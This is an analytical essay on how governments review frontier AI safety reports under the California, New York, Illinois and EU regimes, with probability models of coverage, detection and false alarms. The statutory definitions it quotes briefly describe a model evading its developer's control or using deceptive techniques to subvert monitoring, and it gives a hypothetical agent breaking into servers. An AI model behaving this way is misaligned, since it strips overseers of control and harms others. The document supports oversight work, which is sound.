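# Government review of frontier AI safety reports: what makes it effective

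## Who files safety reports, what they contain and which governments read them

In a frontier AI safety report, a company that builds the most capable AI models tells a government or the public what severe harm those models could do and how the company guards against it. Several companies began publishing these reports voluntarily. The European Union and California now require them, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Whether government review does any good depends on what the reports must contain, who may see them, how much the officials reading them understand and what those officials can do in response.

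An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests to the US Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have since written their own laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws already enacted.

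### Who counts as a frontier developer

The state laws determine which developers they cover by how much computation went into training a model. Training adjusts an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a developer can count the arithmetic operations this takes. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The count includes later rounds of training, so a developer that builds on its own earlier model adds the new operations to the old.

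A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. New York adopted the same revenue and computing thresholds when it amended its law in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois uses the same computing threshold. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth as high, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

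Neither number measures danger. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and it told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who the law covers. For now, developers calculate for themselves whether they are covered. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a business that only buys an AI application does not become a frontier developer, and that a headquarters in another state does not exempt a company from New York's law.

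### What each document contains

The *safety framework* is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. Those about the models are the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the review of both before release or extensive internal use. Others concern the company, such as its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. The tenth is risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

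The developer must also comply with its own framework. This is the law's main constraint on the developer, because the developer sets its own thresholds. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) covers the same ten subjects in slightly firmer language. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. It is not yet known how much weight New York's regulator will give to that difference.

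A *transparency report* concerns one model, and developers usually publish it as part of a *system card*, the public report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Both states accept a system card in its place. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which describes the model's dangers. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Because the law requires only summaries, companies can keep the full test results private.

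Under both statutes, a company must publish a transparency report once it deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties for use, modification or similar purposes. Giving an outside evaluator access to a model does not count as deployment. Internal use does not count either, so a company can use a new model for its own research for months without having to publish a transparency report.

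For that period the state receives an *internal-use risk summary*, a confidential document that large developers submit periodically. The law requires a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", so a developer must pass on the assessments it makes, but the clause sets no minimum for what an assessment has to examine. The depth of the summary depends largely on what the developer has promised in its framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

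An incident notice is even shorter. On the reporting form in both states, the filer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for more than the California and New York laws. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act. Signatories send a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI models. Under the July 2025 text of the Code's safety and security chapter, the signatory describes the model, documents how it found, analyzed and reduced the severe risks, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must also justify its judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The California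 and New York laws require summaries of assessments and results but no argument for release.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

How much of this reaches a state office depends on two definitions, which California and New York word almost identically. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

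- it provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The single-incident condition excludes much more. For example, ten thousand separate frauds committed with a model's help would fall outside the definition, however large the total loss, unless one of them met the threshold on its own.

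A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of four things:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a death or bodily injury that follows from "loss of control of a frontier model";
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out such behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

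The first three require that somebody has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to notify either state. If an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into another company's servers and caused a few million dollars of damage, the natural reading of the text is that the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. Deception is therefore the only item on the list that gives early warning, and the developer is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The National Law Review sensibly advises companies to assess the facts against the definition and document their conclusion.

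California's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting an event that the company has no duty to report.

The EU Code defines serious incidents more broadly. They include disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches (including the theft of model weights), deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A signatory whose weights were stolen would have five days to tell the AI Office.

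### The duties as they stand in December 2026

| Regime | Document | Who files | Who receives it | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model Report | Signatories of the Code of Practice | AI Office | Before the model goes on the EU market | Confidential |
| EU | Serious incident report | Signatories of the Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Confidential |
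| California | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Public |
| California | Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Anyone, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment | Public |
| California | Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Confidential |
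| California | Critical safety incident notice | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Confidential |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety framework and transparency report | As in California | Anyone, on the developer's website | As in California | Public |
| New York, from January 2027 | Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | State publishes a list of filers |
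| New York, from January 2027 | Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | 30 days after each quarter, or on an agreed schedule | Confidential |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident notice | All frontier developers | DIGIT | 72 hours | Confidential |

Only the European and Californian duties in the table are already in force. California's began in January 2026, and reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due a year later.

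The EU's AI Office can demand information from model providers without waiting for them to file a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against them, and on 29 August it sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, backed by fines. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients.

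Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services reads the reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the period also starts sooner. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start once the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to hold "a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company cannot delay the report until it finishes investigating. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)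 notes that in New York this alert does not replace the 72-hour report. Members of the public may report incidents in either state.

The two states also differ on who sets the schedule for internal-use summaries. A California developer may replace the three-month cycle with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change. If a new model can go from first internal use to release within a few months, a developer on a slow schedule might not send its summary until after the release.

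Of the two states, only New York keeps a register. DIGIT opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a disclosure statement that names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. The statement contains nothing about safety, but the state can use it to see which companies must file the other documents and whom to call. Cal OES has no such list, so it would have to notice on its own that a company had failed to file.

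Developers in both states do not send their frameworks to the regulator, so officials find them on the developers' public websites. New York could change this by rule, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets DIGIT require developers to submit their frameworks and to supply more information after an incident. A new state-backed research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026).

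Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law follows the same core template as California's and New York's, with similar definitions and thresholds. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, published before the signing, reports that the bill lawmakers passed had the same 72-hour and 24-hour incident deadlines as New York's law.

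Illinois adds a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit confirms that a company complies with its own framework. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass. Even so, the audit gives someone outside the company a reason to look at its records every year, which neither of the other state laws does. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

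The three laws may be similar by design. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set, in which California contributes transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

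### Voluntary arrangements

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models that developers agree to share, sometimes before release. Unlike Cal OES or DIGIT, they can work with the model itself and form their own view of it, but developers can decline to take part.

The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes an executive order that adopts a voluntary safety standard for frontier models, similar in content to the state laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary accord, on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

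In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a binding alternative that would make the states' approach national and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. California and New York may each already designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own and accept compliance with it instead. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of every report they filed with federal authorities under such a rule.

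### The reasoning behind the state laws

The state approach is called "trust but verify", a name taken from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by an expert group whose recommendations the legislature cited in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Lawmakers can avoid both risks by passing a law that produces evidence. The government trusts companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work.

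The writers know the subject firsthand. One has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

SB 53 specifies in detail what developers must write and when, but has little on government review. Cal OES "shall review" developers' incident reports. No similar clause requires it to review the frameworks, the transparency reports or the internal-use summaries, although the attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken promise. New York's law has the same imbalance. Ziosi and her co-authors, who support the approach, write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Much of the verification therefore depends on how officials choose to carry out the law.

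## What it means for a review to be effective

SB 53 leaves much of the reading to officials' discretion, so a state could hold a full set of documents about a dangerous model and do nothing with them. A review is effective if it improves a decision in time to matter.

The decision may belong to the developer, which could delay a release or add a safeguard, or to a regulator, which could open an investigation. It may also belong to a legislature, which can learn from a year-old report, but the same report is useless to a regulator deciding whether to object to next week's release. A review can also be effective when it correctly finds nothing wrong, because it can keep officials from pressing a company to hold back a safe model.

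### Disclosure, audit and licensing

Public disclosure relies on buyers to act on the information. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) defines disclosure as the systematic measurement and reporting of product quality. Customers are supposed to use it to avoid poor products, which pushes sellers to improve or leave the market. This works badly for catastrophic risk, because the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen may never have bought anything from the developer. Government review gives the information to officials who are supposed to act on behalf of those potential victims.

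A review does not have to be public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers assessments that a developer hosts and outside evaluators carry out. It treats publication as a separate choice, with options ranging from complete silence about the assessment to detailed, continuing public reports. Silence keeps vulnerabilities and trade secrets confidential and may make developers more willing to take part. A middle option gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

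An audit compares a company's conduct with a standard, which in Illinois will be the company's own framework. Under a licensing system, a company cannot act until an official permits it. Neither California nor New York licenses frontier models, so an official in either state who reads an alarming report has to persuade the developer or find some other legal power.

Review is also only one source of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a package that includes published information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harm after release. Officials who miss a danger in a developer's report may still learn of it from one of these other sources.

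### Four steps from danger to response

Suppose that a model has a serious danger. For a report to lead to a timely response, four things must happen:

1. **Coverage:** the danger falls under a question that the developer has to answer.
2. **Truthfulness:** the developer's answer is true. A company that tests carelessly and sincerely reports that it found nothing fails at this step, as does a company that lies.
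3. **Detection:** the reviewer notices the danger in the answer.
4. **Action:** the government acts in time.

Each step has a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and the chance that all four succeed is the product of the four. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI safety reports. With the invented values 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the calculation is:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.22

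The government would respond in time to fewer than one in four dangers, even though each step works at least half the time. If the probability of action rose from 0.5 to 0.9, that share would rise to 40%.

The same improvement helps more at a weak step than at a strong one. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to each step in turn while leaving the other three unchanged.

| Step improved | Change | New result | Gain |
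|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.032 |
| Truthfulness | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.028 |
| Detection | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.028 |
| Action | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.269 | 0.045 |

The gain from improving one step equals the size of the improvement times the product of the other three probabilities, so a given improvement helps most at the weakest step. The result also cannot exceed the weakest step's probability, so it would be only 0.5 even if coverage, truthfulness and detection were all perfect. A step's probability can even be zero. Coverage is zero for thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone, so better readers of incident notices would not help California or New York learn of such a theft.

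This comparison is between equal gains and leaves out how hard each is to achieve. New legal powers may take years to enact, while an office might rewrite a form in a month. It can make sense to make the easier improvement first, even if the step it improves is already fairly strong.

### How the steps affect one another

The success rate of a review is average truthfulness multiplied by the detection rate among all true answers, which can differ from the average of the companies' detection rates. Suppose that half of all dangerous models come from a company that always answers truthfully, and so clearly that reviewers always notice the danger. The other half come from a company with a truthfulness of 0.6, whose true answers reviewers understand only 60% of the time. Truthfulness and the companies' detection rates both average 0.8, which suggests a success rate of 0.64. The actual rate is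 0.68, because most of the true answers come from the company that writes clearly, which raises the detection rate among true answers to 0.85.

An improvement at one step can also strengthen or weaken another. A company that expects skilled reviewers has more reason to tell the truth. A longer list of questions may cover more dangers but leave less time to read each answer. Greater power to punish can make companies less willing to admit problems. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which sellers who must disclose what they know choose to learn less. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

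Stronger powers can still be worthwhile even if truthfulness falls in response. Suppose the probability of action rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and truthfulness falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The result is 0.30, up from the original 0.22. The stronger powers would do more harm than good only if truthfulness fell below about 0.44.

The calculation also counts every false answer as a failure, although a good reviewer will catch some of them. If reviewers caught a quarter of the false answers in the original example, and the government acted on half of those cases, the result would rise by a little under 0.02. The increase is small because false answers are fairly rare in the example. If most answers were false, catching them would matter far more.

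### False alarms

So far every model has been dangerous. In practice most reports probably hide nothing serious, and reviewers will sometimes raise concerns about safe models.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an office receives 40 reports and 2 of them hide a serious problem. A reviewer catches 80% of the hidden problems and wrongly flags 10% of the other reports. On average, the reviewer correctly flags 1.6 reports (80% of 2) and wrongly flags 3.8 (10% of 38), so only about 30% of the flags are correct. An official who receives a flag should therefore expect it to be a false alarm, even though the reviewer judges about 90% of all reports correctly.

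If the office instead receives 400 reports and the number with a hidden problem stays at 2, the same reviewer raises 41.4 flags, of which 1.6 are still real. If the office can follow up only 5 flags and picks them at random, it will on average reach about 1.5 real problems when there are 40 reports and 0.2 when there are 400. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but with 400 reports the office will probably not investigate any of the real problems the reviewer flagged.

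A real office would start with the flags that looked most serious rather than pick at random, so the way officials sort incoming reports matters. Ziosi and her co-authors name the triage of incident information as an early design choice that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Developers can make the sorting harder without breaking any rule. A company that fears a penalty for leaving something out can protect itself by reporting every minor anomaly.

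Reducing false alarms may help more than catching more problems. In the 40-report example, a reviewer who caught every hidden problem but wrongly flagged 10% of the other reports would raise 5.8 flags, 34% of them real. A reviewer who caught only 80% of the problems but wrongly flagged 2% of the other reports would raise 2.4 flags, 68% of them real. The second reviewer misses more problems, but officials have much better reason to act on each warning. False alarms also affect the action step, because each one delays a safe model or uses an investigator's time, and after several of them officials may respond more slowly to the next warning.

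### The developer as an interested author

A company that writes a safety report has a stake in its contents. A frank account of a danger could delay a profitable release, put off customers or give a plaintiff evidence. Economists have a well-known argument, however, that self-interest will lead almost every seller to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

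Suppose five companies have products with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers cannot see the scores, but each company can prove its own at no cost. If every company stays silent, buyers assume that each product is average and value it at 3. The companies with scores of 4 and 5 do better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent company has a score of 1, 2 or 3, so they value its product at 2, and the company with a score of 3 publishes. Buyers now value a silent company's product at 1.5, so the company with a score of 2 publishes too. The company with a score of 1 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

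If the argument applied to AI, officials could read every gap in a safety report as an admission. But the argument depends on the seller's ability to prove its claims and on eight further premises that Dranove and Jin list, most of which do not hold for frontier AI.

| Premise | Does it hold for frontier AI safety reports? |
|---|---|
| The seller can prove its claims to the reader | Mostly no. A reader of a summary has neither the model nor the full test results. |
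| Quality has one well-defined dimension | No. A model may be of little use to someone building a biological weapon and very useful in a cyberattack. |
| Sellers know the quality of their own products | No. Tests miss some dangers, and developers do not test for every danger. |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. Details of a test can expose vulnerabilities and trade secrets. |
| Rival sellers do not react to one another strategically | Doubtful. A small number of large companies compete at the frontier. |
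| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Doubtful. A customer may pay for a more capable model but not for a lower risk to strangers. |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. An investor may welcome a capability that alarms a regulator. |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Often no, according to experiments. |
| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | No. Nobody has reliable figures on how dangerous frontier models are in general. |

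The most serious problem is that a developer may not know the answer. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers are uninformed, those with bad products can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Similarly, a developer that found a danger and left it out looks the same as one that never ran the test. The loose wording of SB 53's clause on internal-use summaries makes such omissions easier.

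Developers also write for readers who want different things. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains why a company that is unsure of its audience's preferences may choose to say nothing. A strong result on a hacking test could please a business customer and worry a state official, and the developer cannot be sure who will react more strongly. An entire industry may also prefer silence. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers. All of them, even those with less harmful cigarettes, were reluctant to disclose long-term harm because disclosure would have reduced demand for every brand. For the same reason, a developer with a relatively safe model might hesitate to publish evidence that AI agents in general are hard to control.

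Finally, readers tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback about their mistakes. Officials who review AI reports will get little such feedback, because catastrophes are rare and a missed danger may take years to come to light. VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence", and the officials may need the same help.

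The state laws have an advantage over a voluntary system because they rule out complete silence, but a developer can still leave gaps in a required report. Even a suspicious official cannot tell from a gap alone whether the company found something bad, was protecting a trade secret or never looked, so the sensible response is to ask the company.

### Do unread reports have any value?

If nobody reads a report, no reviewer can detect a problem from it or prompt a response. The report may still have value, because writing and storing it can have effects of their own.

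To write a report, a company has to work out what it thinks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 requires a framework to explain why the company believes its assessments and safeguards are adequate. An employee who has to write that explanation may discover that nobody ran an important test. This benefit depends on whether the company takes the work seriously. If staff learn that no one asks about the reports, they can resubmit last quarter's text with a new date.

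A report also creates a record that lawyers can use later. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls transparency alone insufficient but acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments. A company has a reason to keep its promises if it knows a court may compare them with its conduct. SB 53 weakens this incentive somewhat by exempting good-faith false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might therefore escape liability if it ran weak tests and believed the results. Any lawsuit would also come too late to prevent the harm, though it could compensate some victims.

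Outsiders can read the public documents even if officials do not. A researcher who notices that a company has quietly dropped a test can tell a journalist or a legislator. But the public may not know the documents exist. Dranove and Jin note that most consumers are unaware of hospital report cards, although newspaper coverage seems to raise awareness. Outsiders also cannot read confidential documents. During the passage of SB 53, legislators moved assessments of internal use from the public disclosures to the confidential summaries, so nobody outside the company will read those assessments if Cal OES does not.

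Unread reports are therefore still useful, and public ones are more useful than confidential ones. But they discipline a company mainly because it believes someone might read them. An office that could not read every report could preserve much of that effect by examining a random sample in depth and asking hard questions about it.

### False reassurance

A weak review can also do harm, if people trust a model more because the government has looked at a report about it.

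In the example with 40 reports, a reader who knew nothing else would put the chance that a given report hid a serious problem at 2 in 40, or 5%. The reviewer who catches 80% of the problems leaves an average of 34.6 reports unflagged, of which 0.4 hide a problem. A report that passes therefore has a 1.2% chance of hiding a problem, so the reader can reasonably feel somewhat safer.

A weaker reviewer might catch only 20% of the problems and still wrongly flag 10% of the other reports. That leaves 35.8 reports without a flag, of which 1.6 hide a problem. A report that passes therefore has a 4.5% chance of hiding a problem, hardly lower than before the review. An outsider would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart, since the better one raises 5.4 flags and the weaker one 4.2. If a hospital or a power company relaxes its own precautions equally after either review, the weaker review could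 leave it in more danger than no review at all.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors similarly relied on credit ratings from agencies that the bond issuers chose and paid. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro in which agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. Disclosing conflicts of interest may not solve the problem. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue that people do not discount advice enough when they learn of the adviser's conflict, and that disclosure can make the adviser feel freer to exaggerate.

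The analogy is imperfect, because California and New York do not rate or approve models, and receiving a report does not mean endorsing it. But a company can truthfully advertise that it complies with the state's frontier AI law, and a customer could easily take this to mean that someone has checked the model. Officials can reduce the risk of this misunderstanding by saying exactly which documents they read, which claims they tested and which they took on trust.

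They can also measure how good their reviewers are. According to Dranove and Jin, many motor vehicle departments anonymously test car emissions inspectors, because inspectors can win business by passing cars that should fail. An AI office could give its reviewers some reports with known problems, without telling them, and count how many they catch. The result would be reliable only if the planted problems were about as hard to spot as real ones.

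The risk of false reassurance is a good reason not to advertise a weak review, but a poor reason to have no review. If the original calculation is roughly right and a government responds in time to 22 of every 100 dangers, public trust in the process would have to cause a lot of extra carelessness to cancel the benefit. If the figure is 2 in 100, a little extra carelessness would be enough, so the worst case is a heavily publicized office with few staff.

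### How countries score on receiving and handling reports

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an index published in Beijing in November, offers some evidence on how many governments get as far as handling a report. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The project's two leaders come from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include people from AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. The index places each country in one of five tiers on each indicator and gives no overall ranking. The top two tiers, S and A, stand for "relatively stable arrangements".

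Only 6 of the 24 countries reach those tiers for reporting AI incidents and near misses. To reach tier A, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record since 2024 that officials received or handled a specific incident report. A country with a law and a web portal but no such record stays in tier B. This rule is sensible because it separates governments that have handled a report from those that have only asked for one.

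Ten countries reach the top two tiers on disclosure, but the standard is easier to meet. A country can reach tier A with a legal duty to disclose, companies that publish reports or safety commitments, and official guidance on how to disclose. Only tier S requires evidence that an authority supervised or checked the disclosures. In some of the 10 countries, companies may therefore be publishing documents that no official reviews.

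The index covers much more than frontier developers. The incident indicator counts any AI incident, and the disclosure indicator includes rules on labeling AI-generated content. Neither measures whether officials understood what they received. The index also relies on public evidence, which puts countries that handle reports in confidence at a disadvantage. Cal OES's first summary of incidents is due only after the index's cutoff, so any reports it had handled by August could easily have left no public record. The index warns that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists.

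Even so, one gap in the results fits the arithmetic of the four steps. Sixteen of the 24 countries (67%) have stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% have them for responding to an incident and learning from it.

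## Questions that can reveal a danger

A question helps a reviewer only if a truthful developer would have to answer it differently for a more dangerous model. Suppose a state office asks, "Do you have a process for assessing biological risk?" Every large developer will say yes, whether or not its model could help someone make a weapon, so the office learns only about the company's procedures.

A *discriminating question* is one whose honest answer would differ depending on whether the model is dangerous. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an answer points one way or the other:

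likelihood ratio = probability of the answer if the model is dangerous ÷ probability of the answer if the model is safe

If the ratio is 1, the answer is equally likely whether or not there is a danger, so the official should not change their mind. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, and one below 1 is evidence of safety.

### A weak question and a strong one

A reviewer could ask this instead of the question about process: "With its safeguards off, how did the strongest version of the model score against human experts on a biological-weapons test? What score would have stopped the release?"

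In the earlier example, an office received 40 reports, 2 of which hid a serious problem. Before reading a report, an official should put the odds of danger at 2 to 38, or 1 to 19. After reading an answer, the official multiplies those odds by the answer's likelihood ratio. The table shows this calculation with invented percentages and sorts the test scores into just two groups.

| Question | Answer | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the answer |
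|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a process? | Yes | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 5.0% |
| Do you have a process? | No | 2% | 1% | 2 | 9.5% |
| What did the model score? | As high as the experts, or higher | 70% | 10% | 7 | 27% |
| What did the model score? | Lower than the experts | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 1.7% |

A "yes" to the process question leaves the official's estimate at 5%. A "no" would be more informative, but an office with 40 reports would receive fewer than one on average. The score question divides the same 40 reports into about 5 that deserve a closer look, of which 1 or 2 hide a problem, and about 35 that are much less worrying than before.

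The official needs the model's score without safeguards because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly even if it could answer correctly, and someone may later get around the refusals or steal the weights. Asking about the strongest version prevents the developer from reporting a test of an early or poorly equipped one. The official also needs the experts' average for comparison, since a score of 60% is reassuring if experts average 90% and alarming if they average 40%. The official asks what score would make the developer stop because a developer that sets this limit after seeing the result can always set it above that result.

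After a bad answer to the strong question, the chance of danger is still only 27%. If the official then asked a different question and received an answer with a likelihood ratio of 5, the chance would rise to 65%. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the second answer is independent evidence. Two tests built from the same virology questions will tend to be wrong together, so an official who multiplied their ratios would become far too confident.

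Lying makes a question less useful, because the ratio depends on the answers developers give. If a third of the developers that should report a high score for a dangerous model reported a low one instead, the 70% in the table would fall to 47% and the ratio from 7 to 4.7. Officials can make lying harder by asking for evidence that is difficult to fake, such as transcripts of test runs that the office picks at random.

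### What a good question asks for

Officials should ask for results as well as a description of the process. They need the description because a low score from a careless test is weak evidence of safety.

Officials should also ask about tests that went badly and tests that the developer left out. Suppose a developer runs five tests on a dangerous model, and each test independently has a 30% chance of making the model look safe. There is an 83% chance that at least one test will make it look safe. An official who sees only that result, and thinks it was the only test, will lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 1.7%. If the developer shows only its best result, the correct estimate is 4.2%. The official can ask which tests the developer ran, which it planned and then dropped, and which broke down partway.

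The number of runs matters because a model can respond differently each time a tester repeats a task. If a model can break into a certain computer system in 5% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a real attacker may be able to try thousands of times. The chance of seeing at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. "The model did not succeed" is therefore weak evidence after one attempt and fairly strong evidence after fifty.

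Officials can also ask which decision a test result informed, and when. Even a well-run test cannot have influenced the decision to release a model if it finished after the release. Asking who saw the result may also reveal that an alarming score never reached anyone with the authority to delay the model.

An official should also ask what would change the developer's conclusion. If a company argues that its model is safe because the model loses track of any task that takes longer than a day, officials know to ask again when the company gives it better tools for long tasks. A company that cannot name any evidence that would change its conclusion probably did not base that conclusion on evidence.

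### What the EU Model Report asks

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the final text of the EU Code. Commitment 7 sets out the contents of the Model Report in seven measures. The table compares these measures with the internal-use risk summary that California requires and New York will require.

| What a good question asks for | EU Model Report | Internal-use risk summary |
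|---|---|---|
| Results | All test results relevant to understanding the severe risks | A summary of any assessment the developer made |
| The strongest version, without safeguards | A comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited" | Nothing specific |
| A human comparison | Yes, "where applicable" | Nothing specific |
| Omitted tests | Only the reasons for having no outside evaluator | Nothing specific |
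| Number of runs | Only as part of how the developer conducted the tests | Nothing specific |
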